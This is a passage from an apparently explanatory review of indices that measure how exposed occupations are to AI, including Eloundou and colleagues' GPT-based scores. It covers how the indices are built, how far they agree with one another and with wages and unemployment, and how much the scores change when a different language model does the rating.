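Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could easily interpret it, and set it high because they expected actual time savings to be smaller than the estimates. When they labeled tasks themselves, the threshold closely matched whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. This suggests that raters may have been judging whether AI could do the work, which is easier to imagine than how many minutes it would save.

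A rater could also reasonably have learned from the rubric's worked examples to label tasks as exposed without considering time. One example is a task of computer scientists, applying "theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology". It is labeled E1 on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training and a user can describe the principles in a prompt. That explains why a model might contribute, but not why it would halve the time a scientist spends inventing. Another example is scheduling dining reservations. According to the explanation, booking services already automate this and it is unclear what a language model would add, but the task is labeled E2 because someone could build a tool that makes the booking through such a service.

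The quality condition is also looser than it appears. Quality counts as equal if a third party, usually the person who receives the work, "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This test is sensible for an e-mail to a customer, but a patient wouldn't notice a slightly wrong valve area, even though the error might matter a great deal to them later.

#### The α, β and ζ scores

Eloundou and colleagues turn the classes into three scores for each occupation, which differ only in the integration weight δ, the credit for tasks that need added software or image capabilities:

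score = share of tasks in E1 + δ × share of tasks in E2 or E3

The score is called α when δ is 0, β when δ is 0.5 and ζ when δ is 1. The team treats α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound, and uses β for its headline figures. The 0.5 weight is meant to reflect the extra investment that new software requires.

Most of the analysis gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. In an occupation with four core tasks and two supplemental ones, each core task therefore counts for 20% of the total and each supplemental task for 10%. If raters put one core and one supplemental task in E1, two core tasks in E2, and the remaining two tasks in E0, then α is 30%, β is 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%, and ζ is 30% + 40% = 70%.

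The human ratings gave these results:

| Score | δ | Average across occupations | Occupations at 50% or more | Workers in such occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 14% | 2.3% | 3% |
| β | 0.5 | 30% | 21.6% | 19% |
| ζ | 1 | 46% | 47.3% | 49% |

In the 2024 journal version, Eloundou and colleagues reported that 1.8% of jobs had more than half of their tasks affected by a model with a simple interface. The share rose to just over 46% when they included likely software. The range between α and ζ is wide, and a later section examines how much the choice of δ matters.

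β counts a task that needs software as half a task, so its 19% result doesn't quite mean that 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, as people usually describe it. If every task in an occupation could be done in half the time, but only with software, the occupation would score exactly 50%. Since the shares of E0, E1 and E2 (with E3 included) add up to 100%, β is at least 50% exactly when the E1 share is at least as large as the E0 share, however many tasks need software. The 19% are therefore workers in occupations where the share of tasks a chatbot alone could speed up is at least as large as the share that is unexposed even with software.

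The other headline figure, 80% of workers with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, uses a much lower threshold. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks reaches it with just two E1 tasks or four E2 tasks.

#### Who did the rating

These numbers come from two sets of ratings, one by GPT-4 and one by people. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every pair of occupation and task. The people mainly rated detailed work activities. The researchers labeled the activities that clearly required physical work, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the others and some individual tasks. The team then applied the activity labels to the tasks.

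Eloundou and colleagues present human ratings as their primary results. These ratings share a weakness with the machine-learning suitability scores, because annotators mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. The team also had GPT-4 rate exposure, after adjusting its prompt to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels, and collected extra labels where people and GPT-4 disagreed most. The human and GPT-4 ratings agree fairly well for occupations and less well for single tasks.

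#### Which occupations come out highest

Survey researchers, writers and authors, interpreters and translators, and public relations specialists have the highest β scores in the human ratings, all above 80%. Animal scientists are fifth, at 78%, which is harder to explain. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and athletes, have no exposed tasks by any of the measures.

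Exposure generally rises with pay and preparation. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the education, experience and training they require. No workers in the lowest zone are in occupations with a β above 50%, compared with 34.5% of those in the fourth zone, which typically requires a bachelor's degree, and 26% in the fifth. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, found the greatest risk in low-paid occupations.

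The employment data mostly leave out self-employed and informal workers, so the totals may undercount people in the highest-scoring occupations, such as writing and translation, where many work for themselves.

Barbers also scored fairly high, which Eloundou and colleagues call a curious result of not weighting tasks by importance. A barber's task list presumably includes keeping records and ordering supplies, and each of these can count as much as cutting hair. When Eloundou and colleagues used O*NET's importance ratings instead, their overall findings hardly changed. The weighting may therefore have little effect on national totals but a large effect on the score for a single occupation such as barbers.

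#### The limits the team stated

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They wrote that their annotators came from too few occupations to judge unfamiliar work reliably, and that good labels would need people who do the job or know it in depth. They also found that GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the examples in it, and they did not treat either the human or the GPT-4 ratings as ground truth.

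They also noticed that people and the model tended to have trouble with three kinds of task. The first was work such as meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits. The second was work such as counseling, where rules or norms call for human judgment or empathy. The third was work that existing technology could automate. In each case, the answer depends on facts about the workplace that the task statement leaves out.

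Their most serious warning is that the analysis largely fails if occupations don't break down into tasks. They tested other ways of combining the ratings, but reweighting can't test this condition because every version of the scores uses the same task lists.

Even if the task list were complete, judging time from a one-sentence description would still be a problem. A customer service representative knows whether "Refer unresolved customer grievances to designated departments for further investigation" means clicking a button or writing a page of notes, but a rater has to guess how long the task takes now, what software the worker already has, and which part a language model would speed up. Two careful raters could guess differently even if both applied the rubric correctly.

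### Where the indices stand in 2026

The four older indices describe earlier technology. Frey and Osborne wrote about driverless cars and big data, and the suitability rubric was written for programs that learn narrow tasks from large sets of examples. The 47% is therefore not an estimate of what AI could do today. Researchers still use the indices, mostly as baselines for new measures, as Putka and colleagues note, or as components of combined ones. Lund and colleagues describe an ensemble built in 2025 from several published indices, including those of Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson's team, Felten's team and Eloundou's team.

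Felten's index is also still used on its own. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used it to rank the most and least exposed occupations in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. They describe workers as more exposed when AI can perform more of their occupation's tasks. That description would fit Eloundou's scores better, because Felten's index contains no tasks.

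Newer patent studies follow Webb's approach. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* built a new patent-based ranking, and *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) links 3,237 AI patents from 2015–2022 to job tasks. The 2025 study also separates patents that reinforce existing technology from those that change its direction, since the two kinds may affect different jobs.

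Later studies use Eloundou's scores more than any others, often in settings very different from the one they were made for. Lund and colleagues cite a Danish study of chatbot adoption that used the scores to choose occupations and could include only those that matched cleanly between the American and international classifications. A British study from 2026 converts the scores to UK occupation codes and uses them as one of four exposure measures.

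The scores also depend on the model that the rubric described. By mid-2026, according to Lund and colleagues, the best models scored about 26% higher than GPT-4 on an index that combines many capability tests. Ordinary chatbots now search the web and read documents far longer than 2,000 words. The rubric gives both abilities as examples of what requires added software, so a rater applying the same definitions to a current chatbot would have to move many tasks from E2 to E1. Under β, that would double those tasks' contribution to an occupation's score, even though the occupation had not changed.

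## Comparisons between published indices

Almost all exposure indices give one score per occupation code, so researchers can compare them without collecting new data. If one team asks crowd workers about abilities, another asks annotators about tasks, and both put the same occupations at the top, the ranking probably doesn't depend on a quirk of either method. Testing specialists call this agreement between different methods convergent evidence, and exposure indices have only some of it. Mouchel and colleagues cite a 2025 systematic review by Dona Ghosh and three co-authors, who found that researchers use very different proxies for exposure and that their methods often lead to contradictory conclusions.

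### Exposure and pay

One simple comparison is whether the indices single out well-paid or badly paid workers. The five researchers behind the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues correlated each index with wages, and reported the results again in the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization:

| Index | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
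| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −0.07 |
| Webb | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 |

The researchers' review summarizes the evidence as converging on high-wage jobs, while their brief stresses that different methods lead to substantially different conclusions about who is most exposed. Both summaries are fair, because the indices that aim at AI specifically correlate positively with wages, while Frey and Osborne's index correlates negatively. Neither sign is necessarily a mistake, since a cashier's job may be easy to automate and still contain little that a language model could speed up.

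The researchers also rescaled the indices to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The average correlates with wages at 0.30, but it is hard to say what it measures, because an occupation that Frey and Osborne rank near the top and Felten's team ranks near the bottom gets a middling score that matches neither ranking.

### Thirteen scores and a test against unemployment

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared a wider set of measures and tested them against data on people who had lost their jobs. They collected 13 scores from three periods:

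- **Early measures of skill and routine work:** the share of workers with a bachelor's degree, and three scores by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor for computer use, routine cognitive work and routine manual work.
- **Measures of automation risk:** Frey and Osborne's probabilities, a reply to them by Arntz and colleagues, and O*NET's own rating of how automated each job already is.
- **Measures tied to particular technologies:** the scores of Brynjolfsson's, Felten's and Eloundou's teams, and Webb's separate scores for AI, software and robots.

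Frank and colleagues found little agreement between the scores, though they had expected them mostly to agree. Across occupations, one score explains on average 11% of the variation in another (median 7%). The closest pair, Webb's AI and software scores, share only 49% of their variation despite coming from the same method. Some pairs are negatively correlated. For example, occupations with high computer use on Acemoglu and Autor's measure tend to score low on Webb's exposure to software.

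Some of this disagreement is expected, because a graduate share and a robot score aren't meant to measure the same thing. But similar methods also gave conflicting results. Frank and colleagues tracked how much the skill ratings of about 700 occupations changed over time. Ratings tended to change more in occupations that scored higher on suitability for machine learning, but less in those that scored higher on Felten's index. They found this especially surprising because the teams behind both indices had surveyed people about what the technology could do.

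#### The unemployment data

The usual federal statistics count employed people by occupation, but they don't show how many people from each occupation are out of work. Frank and colleagues therefore used monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020, which list benefit recipients by their last occupation. They defined unemployment risk as

risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

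for each occupation group, state and month. If 500 construction workers in a state receive benefits and 9,500 have jobs, the risk is 5%.

Individual scores predicted this risk poorly. The best, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7% of the variation across occupations, states and months. Acemoglu and Autor's computer-use score explained 1.3%, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities 0.1%.

Frank and colleagues then combined 12 scores (all but the graduate share) in one model using LASSO, a form of regression that weights each score and can drop one by setting its weight to zero. The combined scores explained 29.8% of the variation. A baseline model that included education, O*NET skill ratings, state, year and month explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues conclude that each score captures a different aspect of exposure and that relying on only one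 will misrepresent AI's effects. Lund and colleagues take the result as a reason for policymakers to use several scores.

#### What the ensemble's weights show

The weights suggest a narrower reading. A positive weight means that a higher score goes with higher unemployment risk, given the other scores:

| Score | Weight, scores only | Weight, with the baseline controls |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Acemoglu and Autor) | 0.77 | 0.49 |
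| Automation probability (Arntz and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Robots (Webb) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| AI (Webb) | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Computerisation probability (Frey and Osborne) | −0.01 | −0.31 |
| AI (Felten and colleagues) | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Language models (Eloundou and colleagues) | −0.16 | −0.04 |

Most of the predictive power seems to come from older measures of computers, automation and robots. The scores built for AI have negative or near-zero weights. Individual weights are hard to interpret because the scores overlap, but they give no evidence that occupations exposed to language models lost more jobs. The data couldn't have shown such an effect because they end in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

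The unemployment data are also coarse, covering broad occupation groups such as "construction" and "management", of which the US classification has 22 outside the military. If each group has one national value for each score, the model has 12 weights to fit the differences between 22 groups. In an ordinary regression, 12 columns of random numbers would on average account for about 12/21, or 57%, of the variation between groups. Part of the 29.8% may therefore arise because the scores can tell apart groups whose unemployment differs for reasons unrelated to AI. Construction workers, for example, have always had more spells of unemployment than managers. Frank and colleagues found similar gains on held-out data. But if they held out random rows, the same occupation groups would appear in both parts of the data, and the check would not rule out this explanation. Holding out whole occupation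 groups would be a harder test.

The researchers acknowledge that they would have preferred finer occupational data and that the study doesn't establish cause. They calculated agreement between the scores across occupations and found it low, a result that doesn't depend on the unemployment data.

### Agreement between indices that share a source

When two indices do agree, the agreement may come from something they share. Suppose each index score is the sum of true exposure (T), an error that both indices inherit from O*NET (S), and an error of its own (e):

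score = T + S + e

Suppose two indices each combine true exposure, an error they share because both use O*NET, and a separate error of their own. If these three parts are unrelated and account for 40%, 40% and 20% of the variation in each index, the two indices correlate at 0.8, which most researchers would regard as strong agreement. But each correlates with true exposure at only √0.4, or about 0.63. Comparing the indices can reveal their separate errors but not the one they share. For example, if O*NET's task list for customer service representatives leaves out checking chatbot drafts, every index that uses the list leaves it out too.

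*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) examines whether AI exposure is higher in jobs with bad working conditions. Yu measured conditions with 21 O*NET ratings, including hazards, noise, repetition and lack of discretion, and compared them across 754 occupations with Felten's 2021 index and Eloundou's β scores as rated by GPT-4. Under both indices, more exposed occupations had better conditions, and the indices correlated with each other at 0.83. Because both indices and the measure of working conditions draw on O*NET, Yu warns against treating the indices as wholly independent sources and lists this dependence among the study's limitations.

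The two indices also gave different results once Yu compared occupations with similar physical demands, required preparation and wages. The association with β shrank from −0.34 to −0.10, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.21 to 0.02). The association with Felten's index was −0.19, with an interval that excludes zero (−0.32 to −0.05). Whether a researcher reported a clear remaining link would therefore have depended on which index they used, even though the two have a correlation of 0.83. Yu did not test whether the two estimates differ, and their intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a real conflict.

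Researchers often treat agreement between indices as stronger evidence than it is. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, for example, found consistent labor market results under five measures of exposure and believe that this gives the results "added weight". Consistency shows that a finding doesn't depend on one team's formula, but it is much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations if the measures share a database and similar judgments about AI.

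#### The Yale Budget Lab's composite

Combining indices tends to cancel out errors specific to one index, but it doesn't remove errors they all share. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, has put several published measures on a common scale and built a composite from six of them. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, describes the composite as the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the six measures. Any error common to all six would therefore remain in the composite.

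The six measures in the composite come from four research teams. Two are Eloundou's human and GPT-4 ratings, and two are versions of a generative AI score by Eisfeldt and colleagues, one for all tasks and one for core tasks. The others are Felten's index and a score that a Microsoft team derived from conversations with its chatbot. Teams with two measures have more influence on what the measures are taken to have in common. The composite excludes Webb's AI score because it had much less in common with the rest. That is sensible for summarizing the majority, but the calculation can't distinguish an index that differs because it is wrong from one that differs because the others share a mistake.

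The composite has some advantage over its parts. Adhikari compared the measures with records of Claude use in 586 occupations, and the composite's rank correlation with use was 0.64, against 0.49 to 0.60 for the single measures. Those records are also linked to occupations through O*NET's task statements, so even this comparison is not fully independent of O*NET.

Agreement between indices would be more informative if one of them used task data from outside O*NET. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) builds an index from surveys of British workers, with about 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. If it ranked occupations much as Eloundou's scores do, O*NET's omissions would be unlikely to explain the similarity. However, language models rated the tasks for both indices, so any error the models share would still affect both.

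### Discriminant validity and cognitive work

A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing and differ from measures of other things. Psychologists call the second requirement discriminant validity. If a new test of musical talent correlates at 0.9 with years of piano lessons, it may be measuring lessons rather than talent, even if it agrees closely with other talent tests.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, applied this idea to three exposure indices across 773 occupations. Rai compared them with simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability an occupation requires:

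| | Felten's index | Eloundou's GPT-4 scores | Webb's AI index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with cognitive content | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with Felten's index | – | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with Eloundou's scores | 0.86 | – | −0.03 |

Felten's and Eloundou's scores also have strong negative correlations with manual ability (−0.91 and −0.83). Rai concludes that both mostly re-label cognitive content. The scores correlate much more weakly with a standard measure of how routine an occupation's tasks are (−0.33 and −0.30), so they overlap with the general level of cognitive ability rather than with the older distinction between routine and non-routine work.

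The overlap is unsurprising for Felten's index, which averages over O*NET's ability ratings, so an occupation that relies on comprehension and reasoning will score high almost automatically. Rai also found that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation across the AI areas behind the index. Progress in image recognition therefore produces nearly the same ranking of occupations as progress in language modeling, although the two technologies presumably help different workers.

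Rai's calculations come from a single-author working paper posted in July 2026, and other researchers have not yet repeated most of them. Yu's correlation of 0.83 between Felten's and Eloundou's scores supports Rai's 0.86. Both are higher than the strongest correlation Frank and colleagues found between any two scores, which was about 0.70. Frank and colleagues used the 2018 version of Felten's index, while Rai and Yu used the 2021 version, which may explain much of the gap.

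#### Wages once cognitive content is held constant

Scores on all three indices rise with wages, as in the ILO's comparison. Rai found that controlling for cognitive content reverses this association for Felten's and Eloundou's scores, so among occupations that require similar cognitive ability, those with higher scores pay less. The same control nearly eliminates a much-cited divergence in the wages of exposed occupations that began before ChatGPT. Controlling for how routine the work is barely changes either result. Webb's scores have a weaker association with wages, which stays positive under the cognitive control.

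If exposed occupations are simply cognitive ones, other changes in office work at the same time, such as a fall in hiring at technology companies, will look like effects of AI in studies that use the scores. Rai recommends that these studies control for cognitive content.

#### The case for a cognitive measure

One reply is that exposure to AI may depend mostly on how cognitive a job is. Language models read and write text, so a good measure of exposure to them should be high for lawyers and low for roofers, just as a good measure of workers' exposure to rain would correlate strongly with time spent outdoors. On this view, the correlation of 0.70 counts in favor of Eloundou's scores.

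A correlation with cognitive content doesn't by itself make an exposure score invalid. But it doesn't show that the score adds anything to a plain index of cognitive ability, which would be simpler to produce and wouldn't need a rubric. A useful test is whether, among equally cognitive occupations, those with higher scores are the ones AI can help most. The correlation is 0.70 for Eloundou's scores, which leaves 51% of their variation unexplained by cognitive content, and 0.85 for Felten's, which leaves only 28%. The unexplained variation could be information about AI or just noise.

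The wage reversal may even mean that exposure scores measure something beyond cognitive content. A proofreader and a chief executive both do cognitive work, but a language model could probably speed up more of the proofreader's tasks, and proofreaders earn less. A score that captured this difference would be negatively associated with wages after controlling for cognitive content. And if exposure is largely cognitive, that control removes part of the real effect along with the confounding. Studies would do better to report estimates with and without it.

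Webb's index avoids the overlap with cognitive content, but that alone doesn't make it a good measure of exposure, and Rai notes that its validity is untested. Webb and Eloundou's team both started from O*NET's task statements and produced almost unrelated scores, while Felten's team started from O*NET's ability ratings and produced scores close to Eloundou's. Felten's and Eloundou's teams both used people or language models to judge what AI is relevant to, and Webb did not. Those judgments may be a bigger source of agreement than the database, either because they are right or because the raters share the impression that AI is good at office work.

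### Three large gaps between similar indices

Two indices can agree closely overall and still give very different scores to particular occupations. Mouchel and colleagues built a new index with the same four exposure classes as Eloundou's team, and the two rank occupations almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Even so, 65% of occupations score at least 0.05 lower on the new index, 7% score at least 0.05 higher, and a few move most of the way across the scale:

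| Occupation | Eloundou's GPT-4 scores | Mouchel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The new index uses a different method. Seven language models rated each task and could consult news and research passages about AI. They had to split the task into smaller steps and classify it by the step that takes up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues then combined the ratings to fit records of Claude use, which lowered the average score.

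**Court reporters'** score probably fell because of the rule about the most time-consuming step. Much of a court reporter's time presumably goes on attending hearings, which a language model can't shorten, although producing a transcript looks like ideal work for one. The credit for added software makes almost no difference to the old score, because a β of 0.96 is possible only if at least 92% of the occupation's work is in E1, the class for tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up.

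General pediatricians score 0.48 on β, which gives half credit to tasks that need additional software. Their score may therefore rest almost entirely on programs that raters only had to imagine. GPT-4 put 41% of all tasks in the two classes that need software or image capabilities, while the seven models put between 12% and 24% there. When a rater moves such tasks to the unexposed class, the score of an occupation like this one drops from nearly 0.5 to nearly 0. The rule about the most time-consuming step would also lower the pediatricians' score, because their central task is examining a child in person.

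**Paralegals** moved up, most likely because the new rubric describes a more capable chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account. Searching for cases and assembling documents can therefore earn full credit instead of half.

These explanations fit the scores, but the comparison can't confirm them because Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the raters and the instructions together. No outside experts checked the new labels, so the 0.75 gap for court reporters doesn't show which index is more accurate. Researchers would have to change one of these choices at a time to measure each one's effect.

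## Experiments that change the rater

An experiment can isolate the effect of the rater by changing only the rater and keeping the tasks and rubric fixed. Eloundou's team did this in 2023 with people and GPT-4 as raters, and economists have since repeated the experiment with newer models.

### People and GPT-4

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, a British study of nine rating models, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 and the human annotators chose the same class for 66% of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. Some of this agreement is due to chance. The human scores imply that about 54% of tasks were in E0, 14% in E1 and 32% in the classes that need software or images. Two raters who picked classes at random in these proportions would agree 0.54² + 0.14² + 0.32², or about 41%, of the time. The observed rate is a little over two-fifths of the way from there to perfect agreement.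 The 66% may also overstate how well GPT-4 matches human judgment, because the team had adjusted the prompt to bring its answers closer to human labels.

Errors on single tasks matter less if they cancel out when researchers average about 20 tasks per occupation. Some broad patterns did hold when the rater changed. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several older measures at once, both the human and the GPT-4 scores were lower where Webb's robot scores or Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities were higher. But changing only the prompt altered another result. GPT-4's scores had a statistically significant link with Webb's AI scores under the main prompt, but not under a second prompt about overall exposure to language models.

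### Four models and one rubric

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied Eloundou's rubric to O*NET's task statements with three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and compared the results with GPT-4's original ratings. The highest model's mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest's. Agreement between models was as low as 57%, lower than GPT-4's agreement with people in 2023, although the 2023 figure is for activities rather than tasks.

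*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's own university, Northwestern, gives the extremes as 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks. It puts the share of occupations that count as highly exposed at 3% to 51%, but Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), puts that share at 14% to 51%, the same numbers as for the mean. The 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure is the safer figure to quote because it comes from the paper's own abstract.

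The gaps are wider for single occupations. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50%, and Claude 80%. Claude also rated supervisory jobs, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. These jobs mix desk work with work done in person, and a short task statement doesn't give the proportions. O*NET's farm labor contractors, for instance, supervise the employees they supply. A rater who pictures rosters and reports could call that exposed, while one who pictures someone walking through a field would not.

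*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports a similar problem in office work. Eight models rated public-sector tasks and agreed only moderately on the level of exposure. Most of the tasks they disagreed about were administrative or clerical.

Raters agree much more easily about physical work, which seems to account for much of their overall agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, which first screens out physical tasks and then asks what AI could learn to do through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Scores from three recent models correlated with Eloundou's β at 0.91 to 0.92, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that passed the screen. Some of that drop reflects the different question, and some is inevitable because removing the extreme cases shrinks any correlation.

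#### Effects on employment estimates

Yin and colleagues then ran the same employment study once with each model's scores. The difference-in-differences design compared the change in employment among more exposed workers with the change among less exposed ones. In individual-level data, the largest coefficient was 2.4 times the smallest. In county-level data, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant, depending on the rater.

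IZA World of Labor overstates this result by describing it as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains. The positive estimate is statistically insignificant, so it is compatible with no effect or even a small loss. The problem is still serious, because a researcher using the same employment data and method would have reported that AI reduced employment with one set of scores and had no clear effect with another.

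### Why the errors don't cancel out

Economists often tolerate scores that are right on average but off by a random amount for each occupation, because this kind of error predictably shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. If 80% of the variation in a score is real and 20% is random, a true effect of −5 will show up as about −4. A researcher who still finds an effect can treat it as a cautious estimate.

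A difference in the raters' average scores doesn't by itself affect such estimates either. If Claude's scores had all been exactly 0.3 higher than Gemini's, both sets would produce identical coefficients, because a regression uses only the differences between occupations. The average level does matter for headlines such as "half of jobs are exposed".

The damage comes from errors that depend on the kind of work. Suppose there are only three occupations, all the same size, and two raters who disagree only about supervisors:

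| Occupation | Change in employment | Rater A's score | Rater B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Production supervisors | +3% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bookkeepers | −3% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In a straight-line fit, each extra 0.1 of exposure goes with 0.75 points less employment growth using A's scores, but about 0.2 points more using B's. Employment of supervisors may have grown because factories were expanding, with no connection to AI, but B's high score for supervisors makes that growth look like an effect of exposure. Adding more roofers, supervisors and bookkeepers to the data would make both estimates more precise without bringing them closer together.

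Errors can also follow true exposure itself, as when a rater exaggerates or understates every difference between occupations. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, give a formula for this case. They derive it for scores made from records of AI use, but the algebra holds for any imperfect score. Let the score be λ times true exposure plus random noise, and let κ be the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise. If the true effect is β, the estimate in a large sample is

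estimate = β × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

With κ = 20, the estimate is 0.95β if the rater gets the differences right (λ = 1), which is the usual mild shrinkage. It is 1.67β if the rater halves every difference (λ = 0.5) and 0.49β if the rater doubles them (λ = 2), so the bias can go in either direction. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by converting scores to ranks or standard deviations, which removes the scale. Conversion doesn't help with the supervisors, because they are in the wrong place in the ranking.

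### Nine raters of British jobs

Henseke and colleagues start from the finding by Yin's team and ask which changes of rater matter most. They take their tasks from the British Skills and Employment Surveys instead of O*NET. In these surveys, workers say how important each of up to 44 activities is in their own job, such as writing long documents or persuading people. Two workers in the same occupation can therefore get different scores, which is impossible with O*NET's single list per occupation.

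Nine models, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer of GLM, rated each activity separately for 25 broad occupational groups, 1,100 combinations in all. The rubric keeps the classes E0 to E3 but counts a task as exposed if AI saves 25% of the time instead of 50%. Because activities such as solving problems are so broad, the model also gives a probability for each class instead of choosing one. If a model gives an activity a 30% chance of being E0, 50% of E1 and 20% of E2, the activity scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each worker's score is the average over activities, weighted by the importance the worker gave them.

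The team measured how consistently the 1,100 combinations kept their order when only one thing changed. A value of 1 means an identical ordering:

| What changed between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed, so the same model answered the same prompt again | 0.96 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 0.89 (GPT-4o) |
| The wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| The model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
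| The model version, within Google | 0.75 |
| The company that made the model | 0.76 |

Getting similar scores from the same model twice therefore makes them look more reliable than they are. A new version from the same company can change the ranking as much as switching to a competitor's model.

#### Stable rankings and unstable levels

Rank correlations between pairs of the nine models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. The share varied so widely because job scores are bunched together, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a modest shift in the average moves a large part of the workforce above 0.5. Any headline figure that counts jobs above a cutoff has this weakness.

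The models' rankings agreed much more closely than those of the four models Yin's team tested, which "barely correlate", in Yin's words as quoted by Northwestern University. The rubric may be part of the reason. When Henseke and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro Eloundou's original rubric, which asks for a single class, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with its ranking under the new rubric, lower than for any pair of different models. Part of the drop is mechanical, since a score that takes only three values produces many ties. Gemini's average score also rose to 0.54, above that of all nine raters.

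#### Agreement with other evidence

The British index has a rank correlation of 0.76 with Eloundou's human-rated scores and 0.75 with the GPT-4-rated scores. O*NET's task lists therefore do not fully explain the Eloundou ranking. The similarity of the two correlations is also evidence against the worry that language models agree only with one another.

The surveys asked workers whether they used software with artificial intelligence, so the team could compare scores with reported use by the same people. Given one worker who reported using AI and one who didn't, the index ranked the user higher about 72% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Eloundou's rubric and 50% for guessing. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than workers at the 25th. The difference fell to 15 points when the team controlled for workers' use of other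 digital tools, and to about the same level when it controlled for nine existing exposure measures instead. Exposure had no detectable link with the use of automated machinery, as one would hope for an index about language models.

Averaging over nine models reduces noise and each rater's own bias. Henseke and colleagues calculate that reliability rises from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for nine, using the standard formula 9 × 0.75 / (1 + 8 × 0.75), which assumes that all the raters are equally good. But, as with composites of published indices, averaging leaves any bias that all the raters share. The models' training data probably contain many of the same articles about which jobs AI will change. Workers read such articles too, and those whose occupations appear in them may be quicker to call their software AI. The scores and the survey answers could then agree partly because both reflect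 the same media coverage.

The 44 activities also cover only about a third of working hours. The index assumes the rest of the job is about as exposed as the part the survey covers.

#### Carrying disagreement into estimates

Most studies use one set of scores, so their results leave out the uncertainty about the rater. Henseke and colleagues run every analysis nine times, once per model, and report all nine estimates. They also pool the estimates with a method that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data. The pooled estimate is the average of the nine, and its variance is the usual sampling variance plus the variance between raters. For reported AI use, the two parts of the standard error are 0.027 and 0.020, which combine to √(0.027² + 0.020²), or about 0.034. They call the pooled result a practical summary, since the nine models are not a random sample of all possible raters.

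The procedure gave opposite verdicts in two applications. For pay, the choice of model hardly mattered. All nine sets of scores showed that pay in more exposed occupations had fallen by about 2% relative to less exposed ones after 2022, and disagreement between raters made up only about 5% of the variance. (The decline began before ChatGPT, so the team does not attribute it to AI.)

The choice of model could decide the result for online job advertisements. With scores from any of the nine models, the first analysis showed fewer new advertisements in exposed occupations after 2022. The team then controlled for how easily each occupation can be done from home, which correlates at 0.82 with exposure. The result became positive and significant with seven models and was small and negative with the other two, and 98% of the variance came from disagreement between raters. A researcher using GPT-4o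 would have reported no relationship, while most of the other models would have supported a confident claim that advertisements had grown.

This is probably because the models agree mainly on a broad division between desk work and other work, which the measure of remote work already captures. Once a study controls for remote work, the raters disagree about most of the remaining variation in the scores. Rai's advice to control for cognitive content has the same side effect. It removes a confounder but makes the estimate depend more on who did the rating, so studies that follow it have a greater need for several raters.

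### Why raters disagree

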